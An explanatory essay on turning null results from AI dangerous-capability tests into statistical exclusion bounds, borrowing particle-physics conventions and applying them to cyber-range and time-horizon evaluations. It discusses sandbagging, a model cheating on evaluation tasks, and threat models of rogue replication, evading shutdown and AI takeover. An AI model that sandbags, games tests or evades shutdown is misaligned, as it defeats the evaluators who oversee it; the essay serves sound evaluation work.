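# Minimal threat models and exclusion bounds in AI capability evaluation

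## What it means for a test to exclude a threat

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. Developers run these evaluations before they release a system, and governments and independent testers run them too, mostly on abilities that could help somebody cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a pathogen. A low score on a test of hacking skill cannot by itself show that nobody could use the system to attack a power grid, but a developer may draw that conclusion if the score is low enough, and release the system.

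*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical test. The testers give the system code that contains a security flaw. Exploiting the flaw reveals a hidden piece of text, and the system passes if it submits that text. Human teams compete on puzzles of the same form in "capture-the-flag" contests.

Such a test means little without a *threat model*, a stated account of who causes a harm, by what steps, and what the AI system contributes. In an example from Gekker and colleagues, a decision maker worries that software developers with no security training could use an AI system to attack critical infrastructure, and narrows the worry to insiders, people who already work at the plant or utility. Insiders know their target, so help with researching it from outside hardly matters. They may lack the skill to get from one machine to more important machines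 on the same network ("lateral movement") while still running malicious code. Lateral movement is then the *bottleneck*, the step that fails most often without the AI system's help.

The next step is to set a *capability threshold*, the level of skill below which the threat model treats the harm as infeasible. In the insider case, it could be the ability to move through the network with a high probability of evading detection by standard security software. Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold while designing the evaluation, before any scores are in. This seems right, since anyone who picks a threshold after seeing the score can always set it just above the level the model reached.

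Most threat models involve several steps and several kinds of attacker. A *minimal threat model* keeps only the few parameters that decide whether the harm is feasible. For an insider threat, there might be just one, the rate at which the system crosses a defended network unnoticed. With so few parameters, an evaluator can use a test result to infer which values are plausible. If the system never crosses the network unnoticed during the test, the test has produced a *null result*. The true success rate may still be above zero, but high rates are now hard to believe. Given the assumptions of the test, the evaluator can state which rates the result rules out at a chosen confidence level. The boundary of that set of rates is an *exclusion bound*.

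### Three claims that sound alike

After a null result, people say one of these things and easily slide into the next:

1. The system failed this test.
2. The system cannot do this task.
3. The threat is infeasible.

"It failed" is an observation. "It cannot" and "the threat is infeasible" are inferences, and each needs assumptions of its own.

To conclude that a system cannot do a task because it failed a test, an evaluator has to assume that the system had enough attempts. A system that succeeds one time in three will still fail three times in a row about 30% of the time. The evaluator also has to assume good *elicitation*, the effort (prompting, tools, extra training on similar tasks) that testers spend on getting a system's best performance. A system that fails with a bare prompt may succeed with a working terminal, or with a hundred tries and a way to pick the best one. Finally, the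 evaluator has to assume that neither *sandbagging* nor a broken test caused the failure, since both can produce the same score as inability. Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance by the system, and a test can be broken by a missing file or a grading script that rejects correct answers.

Interpreting a pass requires fewer assumptions, but still some. Gekker and colleagues point out that if the planted flaw appeared in the system's training data, the system may write out a solution from memory. The pass would then show that the system can exploit a known flaw, but not whether it can find a new one.

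Even when a system cannot do a task, concluding that the threat is infeasible depends on three further conditions, which better elicitation does not help establish. First, every route to the harm must require that task. Gekker and colleagues note that most threat models need several capabilities or offer more than one path; an insider who can persuade an administrator to reveal a password does not need sophisticated malware. Second, the evaluator must assume that a person working with the system would do no better than the system alone, or else test the two together. Third, the test must resemble real conditions closely enough. Gekker and colleagues point out that a system with internet access can look up the flaw, so the test no longer measures discovery, but removing access makes the test unlike a real attack, because real attackers are online. A failure offline is therefore evidence against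 the threat only if the system would also have failed with access.

A claim that a threat is infeasible also needs to specify when and where. The decision maker in the insider example cares about the next year in a single jurisdiction, and infeasibility within those limits is a much narrower claim than infeasibility in general.

Evaluators can sometimes replace an assumption with a conservative choice. If they give the system more help than any insider would have, and it still fails, they don't have to guess how much help an insider would have.

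### Exclusion limits in particle physics

Particle physicists have firm conventions for stating what a search that found nothing has ruled out. At the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton collider at CERN, they use two big experiments, ATLAS and CMS, to look for undiscovered particles. Many of the searches concern supersymmetry, a family of theories in which every known particle has an undiscovered partner. A full supersymmetric theory has many free parameters, and a search that finds nothing has slightly different implications for each combination of them.

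*Simplified Models for LHC New Physics Searches* (Alves, Arkani-Hamed and colleagues, 2011) proposed a catalogue of models that each contain a few new particles and a few ways for them to decay. Each model is described by the particles' masses, the rates at which collisions produce them (cross-sections), and the share of decays that follows each route. In one example, a gluino, the partner of the particle that binds quarks together, decays into two quarks and an invisible particle. This model needs only three numbers, which are the two masses and the production rate. If the gluino instead decays through an intermediate particle, the model also needs that particle's mass and the share of gluinos that decay this way. Alves and colleagues find it easier to set the share to 100%, which leaves four numbers, and to present results for a few values of the intermediate mass.

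When the search finds no signal, physicists calculate how many events each combination of parameter values would have produced in the detector, and exclude the combinations that predict too many. *Feebly Interacting Particles* (2023), a workshop report, sets the cut-off at three predicted events for exclusion at 95% confidence when no ordinary process imitates the signal.

The CMS Collaboration (2026), in *Search for supersymmetric particle pair production*, looked for pairs of charginos, which are charged partner particles, in collisions recorded from 2016 to 2018, and found no excess over what known physics predicts. The excluded region lies on a plane with the chargino's mass on one axis and the mass of the neutralino, an invisible particle, on the other. It extends up to chargino masses of 1120 GeV and neutralino masses of 490 GeV (a proton has a mass of just under 1 GeV). CMS drew this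 region by assuming that half of the charginos decay by each of two routes, and that the intermediate particle has a mass exactly halfway between the chargino's and the neutralino's. CMS does not make the much stronger claim that there are no charginos below 1120 GeV.

Some quantities nobody knows, and physicists have a way of handling those as well. Suppose a particle can decay by route A or route B, and the collider makes the particles in pairs. The search has a known efficiency (the share of signal events it picks up) for pairs in which both decay by A, and for pairs in which both decay by B, but not for mixed pairs. Alves and colleagues write the highest production rate that survives the search as

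σ_max = N_max / (B_A² ε_AA + 2 B_A B_B ε_AB + B_B² ε_BB)

where N_max is the largest number of signal events compatible with the data, B_A and B_B are the shares of the two routes, and each ε is an efficiency. To be safe, set the unknown ε_AB to zero, as if the search were blind to mixed pairs. With illustrative figures (N_max of 3, equal shares, known efficiencies of 20%) the search then excludes anything above 30 produced pairs. If it in fact caught mixed pairs equally well, it would have excluded anything above 15. The cautious limit is weaker by a factor of two, and it holds whatever ε_AB turns out to be. An AI evaluator can reason likewise, and count a test as blind to any route to the harm that it did not cover.

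This kind of caution does not protect against a wrong model. *Simplified Models for a First Characterization of New Physics at the LHC* (2008) advised careful interpretation wherever the real physics violates the simplified model's assumptions.

"Excluded at 95%" is also a weaker claim than it sounds. It means roughly that, if the particle existed with those properties, a result showing so little sign of it would occur at most one time in twenty. Feldman and Cousins, in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, warn that readers tend to mistake such figures, which give the probability of the data given the hypothesis, for the probability of the hypothesis given the data. Calculating the latter would require a prior judgement of how likely the hypothesis was. Physicists also remain open to discoveries in excluded regions. An earlier collider had excluded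 Higgs boson masses below 114.4 GeV at 95%, but Grosso, Rodríguez-Benítez and Lyons (2026), in *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics*, observe that most physicists would still have wanted to claim a strong signal there as a discovery.

To exclude a signal, physicists also need to know what the search would have shown had the signal been there, and this may be the most useful requirement to carry over to AI evaluation. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026) explain in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning* why this is hard when a search relies on a classifier trained on the data themselves. If the data contain no signal, the classifier learns nothing about signals, so its failure to find one proves little. Physicists have to add simulated signal events in varying amounts, retrain the classifier, and find how many events the analysis needs to detect the signal.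 Evaluators can check an AI test similarly by giving it to a system or person already known to have the ability. If they fail too, a null result on the test does not exclude the ability.

### Why physicists publish the limit they expected

A limit depends partly on luck. An *upper confidence limit* is the highest rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence. Suppose ordinary processes should produce 3.5 events that look like the signal, but the detector records only 2. Feldman and Cousins calculate an upper limit of 2.7 signal events at 90% confidence. Identical experiments with no signal to find would give an average limit of 4.6. The limit of 2.7 is lower because fewer background events than expected happened to occur, not because the detector was better. Feldman and Cousins therefore recommend that experimenters who see fewer events than they expected report both their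 limit and this average, which they call the *sensitivity*.

Sensitivity generally means what a test could exclude, computed before anyone runs it. Physicists now mostly use the median outcome instead of the average, because a few extreme results hardly move a median (*Open statistical issues in particle physics*, 2008). *Asymptotic formulae for likelihood-based tests of new physics* (2010) formally defines sensitivity as the median statistical significance with which an experiment would reject a signal, assuming that none exists.

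The two limits can differ greatly. With five background events expected and one seen, the same method gives a limit of 1.22 against a sensitivity of 5.18, and *Another Look at Confidence Intervals* (2014) recommends extreme caution in reading a limit when the difference is about this large. An experiment with no ability to detect a particle will still appear to exclude it in 5% of cases. To guard against this, physicists use a ratio called CL_s, which is the probability of a count this low if the signal exists divided by the probability of a count this low if it does not. They exclude the signal only when the ratio is below 5%. If the experiment cannot tell the two situations apart, the ratio stays near one and they cannot claim an exclusion.

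The search for the Higgs boson shows why it helps readers to see both the expected and observed limits. In *Combined search for the Standard Model Higgs boson in pp collisions* (2012), ATLAS physicists expected to exclude masses from 120 to 560 GeV if there was no Higgs boson. They excluded 111.4 to 116.6, 119.4 to 122.1, and 129.2 to 541 GeV. The lowest of these ranges was outside the region they had expected to exclude, and they attributed it mainly to a local shortage of events in one decay channel. Between 122.1 and 129.2 GeV, the search was sensitive enough, but they saw too many events to exclude a Higgs boson, which turned out to have a mass of about 125 GeV. Readers given only the excluded masses would not have known that the lowest range was outside the search's expected reach or that the gap around 125 GeV was within it.

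An observed limit far stronger than the expected range may also mean that the physicists have modelled the background badly, according to *Limit setting procedures and theoretical uncertainties in Higgs boson searches* (2012). Physicists still report observed and expected limits together, for instance in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles with the ATLAS detector* (2026).

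The sensitivity of an AI test depends on the number of attempts, the difficulty of the tasks and the quality of the elicitation. Three attempts, even if all of them fail, cannot exclude at 95% confidence a system that succeeds one time in three, and testers can work this out beforehand. False passes, through guessing or memory, correspond to background events in a particle physics experiment. Elicitation has no such counterpart. Physicists can simulate how their detector responds to a hypothetical particle and check the simulation against known particles, but AI testers have no comparable theory of how often a capable system fails because of poor elicitation. Unlike a particle, an AI system can also sandbag, or deliberately underperform.

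### Three views of a null result

People disagree about how much that difference matters. On the most optimistic view, a small threat model is enough to exclude some threats. If the evaluator picks a step that the harm requires, gives the system generous help, and makes every simplification in the attacker's favour, then a clear failure rules out the threat for now, and adding detail to the model would not change that conclusion.

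Sceptics about elicitation reply that tests bound capability only from below. A success proves that the system can do a task, but a failure proves only that these testers, with these tools and this much time, did not get it to. On this view, even repeated failures with the same kind of attempt do not show that the system cannot do the task.

Others think the inference fails later, in the step from "it cannot" to "the threat is infeasible". They argue that harm takes many steps, attackers differ, and defenders respond, so no single threshold separates safe from dangerous. They think a decision maker needs a detailed risk model that estimates each step and uses a test result as one input among many.

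## How a small threat model turns test results into a bound

A worked example is the easiest way to judge the optimistic view. Its threat is the insider from the earlier example, perhaps a software developer who wants to damage a power plant. An evaluator can get from that threat to an exclusion bound in seven steps.

1. Name the actor and the harm. An employee with an ordinary login shuts down part of the plant within the next year.
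2. Find the bottleneck. As before, it is lateral movement, here from an office machine to the control machines without being noticed.
3. Fix everything else in the attacker's favour. Assume that the employee picks the right target at once and that every unnoticed crossing leads to a shutdown. In the test, give the AI system a login, good tools and plenty of time, and switch off its safeguards.
4. Set the capability threshold. Suppose the decision maker will accept at most a 10% chance that the employee ever gets through. For an employee with one attempt, the threshold is then a success rate of 10%. With three attempts it is 3.5%.
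5. Run the test some number of times, *m*, and count the unnoticed crossings.
6. Compute the upper confidence limit on the success rate.
7. Map the limit onto the parameters, by working out for how many attempts it keeps the employee's total chance under 10%.

The final threat model has only two parameters, the success rate per attempt and the number of attempts. Assumptions replace the rest of the scenario, and all of them except the choice of bottleneck favor the attacker.

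### Why one step can stand for the whole attack

A chain of steps cannot succeed more often than its hardest step. If the AI system crosses the network in one attempt out of twenty, the whole attack works at most one time in twenty, however good the system is at the other steps. This limit holds whether or not the steps influence each other, and the evaluator can therefore leave most of the attack untested.

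Developers use the same reasoning in bottleneck assessments. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, gives the example of novices who want to make a biological weapon. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill holds novices back, testers check whether the model can help them carry out laboratory protocols. A developer can then argue that the risk is low enough, even without safeguards, by showing that the model lacks a necessary ability.

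For the third step, the Forum advises testers to keep versions of the model that rarely refuse requests, and perhaps to train them further in the dangerous skill, because attackers may find ways around the safeguards. It also suggests leaving a margin for techniques that people discover after release, or treating the result as valid only for a limited time, so a bound should state when it expires.

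The Forum calls the choice of threshold one of the hardest parts. Testers often compare novices using the model with human experts. If the novices still do much worse on the key task, the testers conclude that the bottleneck is still in place. This assumes that novices become dangerous only as they approach expert level. Gekker and colleagues mention another option, setting the threshold just above what attackers can already do. The 10% in the insider case is a judgement about tolerable risk that testing cannot determine.

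The second step is the weak point. Experts may pick the wrong bottleneck, and the Forum notes that a model that fails at devising new biological threats may still help an attacker in ways that nobody tested. Two models with different strengths might also get past a bottleneck together that stops each alone. *Deriving Capability Levels From Evaluation Results*, by the security company Irregular, treats a system as a risk if it has all the abilities needed for any one route to the harm, so to rule out the risk, an evaluator has to find a missing ability on every route.

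### The limit after zero successes

Suppose the system succeeds with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent. The chance that it fails *m* times in a row is (1 − p)^m. If *p* is small, a row of failures is unremarkable, but if *p* is large, it would be a strange coincidence. The upper limit *u* at 95% confidence is the rate at which the coincidence would have a probability of exactly 5%:

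(1 − u)^m = 0.05, and so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

Ten failures give a limit of 25.9%, 60 give 4.9% and 300 give 1.0%. When the number of runs, m, is more than about 20, the limit is close to 3/m, so the tester has to double the number of runs to halve it. The 3 appears because e⁻³ is almost exactly 0.05, which is also why particle physicists use a cut-off of three predicted events.

Irregular recommends plotting a system's success rate against task difficulty and taking as its capability level the difficulty at which the rate falls to a preset value, such as 10%. The formula gives the number of runs needed to show that the rate has fallen that far. Failing all ten runs at some difficulty is not enough, because that result is still consistent with a success rate of 25%. Showing at 95% confidence that the rate is under 10% takes 29 failures in a row.

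If there are several routes to the harm, the evaluator needs limits that hold on all of them at once. With three routes, replacing the 5% in the formula with a third of that is enough. After 60 failures on each route, this raises each limit only from 4.9% to 6.6%. Independence between runs matters more. If one broken tool spoils all 60 runs, they provide about as much evidence as a single run, and the formula gives a limit that is far too low.

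What the limit means also depends on whether the runs repeat one task or cover many. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), two government bodies that test advanced models, tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its own choosing on any of them, while the most capable models did so on 20 of the 41 on average. Zero out of 41 gives a limit of 7.0% on Kimi K3's average success rate over flaws like these, but only if the 41 are a fair sample of them. An attacker does not draw flaws at random. If Kimi K3 could exploit one flaw in fifty every time, it would have a fair chance of scoring zero on this test, and an attacker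 would need to find only that one.

### The limit after some successes

When the system succeeds *k* times in *m* runs, the same idea gives a longer equation. The upper limit is the rate at which a result of *k* or fewer successes would have a probability of 5%:

Σ C(m, i) uⁱ (1 − u)^(m−i) = 0.05, summed over i from 0 to k

Here C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *m* runs succeed. Statisticians call the solution the Clopper–Pearson limit, and for *k* = 0 it reduces to the formula above. For ten runs, the limit is 39.4% after one success, 60.7% after three and 85.0% after six. The matching lower limit is the rate at which *k* or more successes would have a probability of 5%.

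The method is cautious because the upper limit falls below the true success rate in at most 5% of experiments, whatever that rate is. Published error bars often leave out 2.5% at each end instead of 5% at one end, which raises the upper limit after ten failures to 30.8%, so readers need to know which convention the tester used. Likelihood ratios, which compare how well two success rates predict the data, are another way to weigh failures, but a confidence limit gives a boundary directly.

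### Attackers who try more than once

An insider who makes *N* independent attempts gets through at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. After *m* failed test runs, *p* is at most *u*, and substituting the formula for *u* gives

chance of at least one success ≤ 1 − 0.05^(N/m)

The limit on the attacker's total chance of success depends only on the ratio of attempts to test runs. If the attacker can make as many attempts as there were test runs, the limit is 95%, which excludes almost nothing. Keeping the limit under 10% requires about 28 test runs for every attempt.

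| Test runs, all failed | Upper limit on success rate | Upper limit on total chance in 10 attempts | Attempts for which total chance stays under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 95% | none |
| 30 | 9.5% | 63% | 1 |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% | 2 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 10 |

The result can be plotted on a plane, like the mass plane in the supersymmetry search, with the success rate on the horizontal axis and the number of attempts on the vertical. The combinations that give the attacker a total chance of exactly 10% lie on a falling curve, N = ln 0.9 / ln(1 − p). Reaching that chance takes about ten attempts at a success rate of 1%, about two at 5%, and one at 10%. Every combination above the curve is dangerous by the decision maker's standard. The test adds a vertical line at *u* and excludes everything to the right of it. The dangerous combinations that remain are above the curve and to the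 left of the line, where the success rate is low and the attacker makes many attempts. The line and the curve cross at about m/28 attempts, and below that number the test excludes every dangerous combination.

More runs tighten the bound, but they cost money. A full-length run of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on one of AISI's simulated networks cost roughly $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. At that price, an attacker can make ten attempts for $850. To exclude a 10% chance that at least one of them succeeds, the tester needs 285 failed runs, which cost about $24,000. Whatever the attacker's budget, the tester has to spend about 28 times as much to exclude a 10% chance of success. A government can afford that against a lone employee, but hardly against a well-funded criminal group.

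Something other than money often limits the number of attempts. An insider whose failed attempts set off alarms may get two or three before someone revokes their access, and 86 failed test runs are enough to bound the risk from three attempts. But someone looking for flaws in a private copy of a program can fail thousands of times unnoticed. These bounds are therefore much more useful for threats in which failure exposes the attacker.

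The assumption that the attacker's attempts are independent is mostly harmless, because if the same obstacle tends to stop every attempt, the attacker's true chance of success is lower than the formula gives. But if the attacker learns from each failure, later attempts succeed more often than the test runs did. The evaluator can account for this by letting the system learn in the same way during the test and counting the whole series of tries as one run.

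### Software that copies itself

Some harms need much more than one success. Take a program that copies itself onto other machines. Each copy makes *N* attempts before somebody deletes it, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, so a copy leaves N × p successors on average. If that average is no more than one, the population eventually dies out, just as an infection does when each patient infects no more than one other person. (The exception is the artificial case in which every copy leaves exactly one successor.)

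After 60 failed test runs, *p* is at most 4.9%, so N × p stays below one for up to about 20 attempts per lifetime. The same 60 failures covered only two attempts by the insider; they cover more by the program because this threat model allows an occasional success. The boundary in the plane is now the curve N = 1/p, and the tester needs about three runs per attempt instead of 28.

Near the boundary, a population of copies can take a while to die out. At the limit, with 20 attempts per lifetime, one initial copy would lead to an average of about 39 copies in total before the last one disappeared. With ten attempts, it would lead to about two, counting the first. A decision maker who cares about the damage done before the copies die out should set the threshold at half a successor per copy or lower. The bound also assumes that nobody keeps releasing fresh copies and that later copies are no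 better at spreading than the first. Tests in this area already exist, such as RepliBench, which AISI built to detect emerging replication abilities in AI systems.

### Completion counts on a 32-step attack

AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses to exploit. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. The goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for it. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the methods include stolen credentials, lateral movement and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code).

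Several choices in the design favour the attacker. The model starts with access to the network, the designers built in a complete path to the goal, and no defenders respond to alarms. Because these conditions are easier than realistic ones, a failure is stronger evidence against the threat and a success is weaker evidence for it.

No model completed all 32 steps until April 2026, when AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model had done so in 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version completed them in 6 of 10. The limits in this table come from applying the formulas above to AISI's published counts. The budget is the maximum number of tokens (word fragments), in millions, that a model could process in one run.

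| Model | Budget | Completed | 95% lower limit | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o; Claude Sonnet 3.7 (each) | 10M | 0 of 10 | 0% | 25.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5; Claude Opus 4.5; GPT-5.1 Codex (each) | 10M | 0 of 15 | 0% | 18.1% |
| The same three (each) | 100M | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45.1% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 100M | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.4 (each) | 100M | 0 of 10 | 0% | 25.9% |
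| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | 100M | 3 of 10 | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100M | 3 of 10 | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100M | 6 of 10 | 30.4% | 85.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 100M | 1 of 10 | 0.5% | 39.4% |

The failures of the earlier models excluded little. Ten failures by Opus 4.6 are compatible with a success rate of 25%, and at that rate an attacker with five attempts would have a better than even chance of finishing. AISI ran these tests to compare models and track progress, and ten runs are reasonable for that. To exclude a 10% success rate for Opus 4.6, AISI would have needed 29 failures, at a cost of about $2,500.

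A bound also applies only to the token budget used in the runs. Fifteen failures with 10 million tokens give a tighter upper bound on the success rate than five failures with 100 million, but they don't show how the model would perform with the larger budget. AISI found that models kept making progress as the budget grew.

Completion counts are a rough measure even for comparing models. If Opus 4.6 and the first version of Mythos Preview had the same true success rate, all three completions would still come from Mythos Preview about one time in ten. The average number of steps completed, 22 against 16, is better evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead. If the later version also had the same true success rate as Opus 4.6, all six completions would come from the later version about one time in 200.

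The first version of Mythos Preview also failed to complete a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control equipment. AISI warned against concluding that the model was bad at attacking such equipment, because the model had got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the range. It never properly attempted the industrial step, so an evaluator could not have used this failure to bound its ability there. The later version finished the range in 3 of 10 runs.

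In December 2026 AISI published results from a harder range, "Zero Energy", which has stronger security and no planted path. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from OpenAI, finished all 12 of its runs, and its predecessor GPT-6 Astra finished all 11 that were not cut short. For both models the upper limit is 100%, which excludes nothing. The lower limit is 78% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 76% for GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that a fault in the range's router made protected services easier to reach than AISI had intended, so these lower limits apply to a somewhat easier network.

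The older GPT-5.6 Sol never finished "Zero Energy", but neither article gives its number of attempts, which readers need to turn the failure into a bound. Three failed attempts would allow a success rate as high as 63%, and twelve would allow 22%. Neither GPT-6 Astra nor GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the "Elite" class, the hardest in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. To get a bound from that result, readers likewise need to know how many challenges the class contains and how often each model tried them.

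### When separately tested steps may be multiplied

The bottleneck argument uses only the hardest step. If two or more steps are hard, an evaluator can often get a tighter bound by multiplying their success rates. The chance that a whole chain succeeds is exactly

p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each factor is the chance of success at that step given that all the earlier steps have succeeded. Multiplying is therefore correct if each test starts from the situation that a successful attack would have produced by then, with the access, passwords and knowledge that the attacker would have.

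Suppose an attack has two hard steps, and the system fails all ten attempts at each when started in this way. To be 95% confident about both limits together, the evaluator computes each at 97.5% confidence, which gives an upper limit of 30.8% on the success rate at each step. Multiplying the two gives a limit of 9.5% for the whole attack. Testing the whole attack would take 30 failed runs to reach the same limit, and each run would be longer.

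The shortcut of multiplying step rates fails when the rates come from unrelated set-ups and the steps share a common cause of success. Suppose a system can complete every step on half of all networks and none on the other half. An evaluator who tests ten steps separately, each on randomly picked networks, will find a 50% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 0.1%, but the true rate for the whole attack is 50%, so the bound is too low by a factor of about 500. The same thing can happen when every machine runs the same security product, or when several steps depend on the same skill. An evaluator who suspects this should instead use the rate of the hardest step, which is a valid limit under any kind of dependence. In this example, that limit is 50%, the same as the true rate.

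Dependence between steps can also make an attack less likely to succeed. A model may manage every step from a fresh start and still fail over a long attack. GLM-5.2, which anyone can download and run, kept pace with Opus 4.6 on "The Last Ones" up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI points out that such a record does not show whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep planning and acting over a long task. If long-range planning was the problem, multiplying the step success rates would overstate what the model can do alone, which is a safe error for an exclusion bound. But a person who restarted the model after each step might get much further with it, so failures on the whole chain would be weak evidence about what the two could do together. A tester could check whether a single step was the obstacle by starting the model where it stalled, with the first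 11 steps already done, and repeating the next step 60 times. If the model failed every time, the 4.9% limit would hold for the whole attack by that route, and the test would take far less computation than 60 full runs.

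## Task length as the single parameter

A cyber range can bound one kind of attack. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has tried to bound several threats at once with a single number, the length of task that an AI system can complete. Length means the time a skilled person needs for the task, not the time the AI system takes. METR argued that some threats require long stretches of difficult work, so a system that usually fails at tasks of a few hours is unlikely to carry them out. In 2025 it used this argument to conclude that two OpenAI models posed little risk of automating AI research or of surviving outside human control. By mid-2026, the best models were solving so many of the test tasks that the argument no longer worked in the same way.

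### From task results to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has a suite of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays professionals to attempt most of them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. An AI system then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length. One way to write such a curve is

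P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the *time horizon* at 50% success, and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. A task of length *h* gives a chance of exactly one half. Each doubling of the length divides the odds of success by 2^b. The 80% horizon is the length at which the curve passes 80%, and it equals h / 4^(1/b).

In November 2025, METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model from OpenAI. These figures imply a *b* of about 0.82. On the same curve, the model would succeed at 29% of 8-hour tasks and 16% of 20-hour tasks. Its success rate would fall to 10%, the limit in the insider example, only at about 39 hours. The 50% horizon is therefore much shorter than the task length at which success becomes rare.

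METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling the data and refitting the curve many times. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, and the upper end serves as the upper confidence limit. Most of the spread comes from the choice of tasks, so the interval mainly shows how much the estimate might change with a different set of similar tasks.

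METR's confidence intervals for time horizons do not cover errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that including the uncertainty in those estimates widens the intervals by 14%, and that accounting for people's failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people METR tested would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The doubling time of the horizons hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

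### METR's argument about GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR assessed GPT-5 in August 2025 and measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. It concluded that neither GPT-5 nor further "incremental" development was likely to make two threats possible:

- **AI R&D automation.** AI systems make AI researchers more than ten times as fast, or otherwise set off a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI.
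- **Rogue replication.** AI systems acquire the resources they need to run without human help, hold on to them, and evade attempts to shut them down.

METR regards both as likely steps toward an AI takeover. It also assessed sabotage inside AI companies in the GPT-5 report, but left it out in November because it had trouble deciding which kinds to cover.

"Incremental" meant an improvement no larger than the one from o3, an earlier OpenAI model, to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that this was circular, since it limited future capability by assuming a limit on it. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR instead asked what OpenAI might build in the next six months if progress continued at its usual pace.

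*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time horizon, found that it doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though the later data suggested about every four. METR estimated the growth rate for OpenAI's models and assumed that OpenAI might have had a model as good as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 60 days before releasing it. It then projected each resampled horizon forward to April 2026. The 97.5th percentile of these projections was 13 hours 25 minutes, about five times the measured horizon. Because other projection methods would give different results, METR adopted a rounder upper limit of 20 hours.

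METR considered a 20-hour horizon too short for either threat but did not say what length either would need. The report therefore gives an upper limit on capability but no threshold to compare it with. This makes the argument hard to reuse, because readers can't tell from the report whether a model with a horizon of 30 or 50 hours would be dangerous.

METR's reasons concern reliability more than task length. To become ten times as fast, researchers could spend only a tenth of their former time on each piece of work. METR argued that, in at least some areas, understanding and correcting AI-written code takes longer than that, so researchers would have to let agents do nearly all of the engineering with little checking. The projected agents would be too unreliable for this. METR expected their 80% horizon to be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, so they would still fail more than a fifth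 of tasks that take a person a day.

A system attempting rogue replication would have to work reliably under attack, since it would need to hide from police and fraud investigators. METR also pointed out that agents able to solve hour-long programming tasks had made catastrophic mistakes when asked to stock a vending machine or organize a small party. It therefore treated performance on its tests as a rough upper bound on real-world performance.

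The conclusion depended on METR's assumption that there would be no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or unusually large increase in computing power at OpenAI. It also depended on OpenAI's assurances that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically, and knew of no evidence contradicting METR's main results. METR did not verify these assurances. OpenAI had a legal right to block conclusions based on non-public information, although METR says it did not change any conclusions in response to OpenAI's review.

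METR checked other assumptions itself. Raising the token budget above 5 million per attempt helped little, and OpenAI's own agent software did worse than METR's. On two software projects that would take a skilled programmer over 20 hours, the model failed all five attempts at each. These projects directly tested the task length that mattered, but five failures are still consistent with a success rate of up to 45% on each project.

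Cheating and faulty tasks made more difference. METR found the model had cheated in 14 of 385 runs and scored those runs as failures. When it counted them as successes and also removed seven tasks that seemed faulty, the horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper end of 17.4 hours. METR thought this was still far from concerning, but 17.4 hours is already longer than the horizon it had projected for the following April, before any allowance for progress. The result also depends on the human times. Raising the projection of 13 hours 25 minutes by 28–47%, as in ErnestScribbler's analysis, gives 17 to 20 hours, and multiplying it by 2.3 gives 31. METR was thus cautious about growth in setting its 20-hour limit, but left little room for measurement errors.

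### The upper limit in 2026

METR also estimated how long a horizon its suite could still measure. It constructed a hypothetical agent that matched the best result any real agent had achieved on each task. This agent had a horizon of about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks. Real models reached that range within months.

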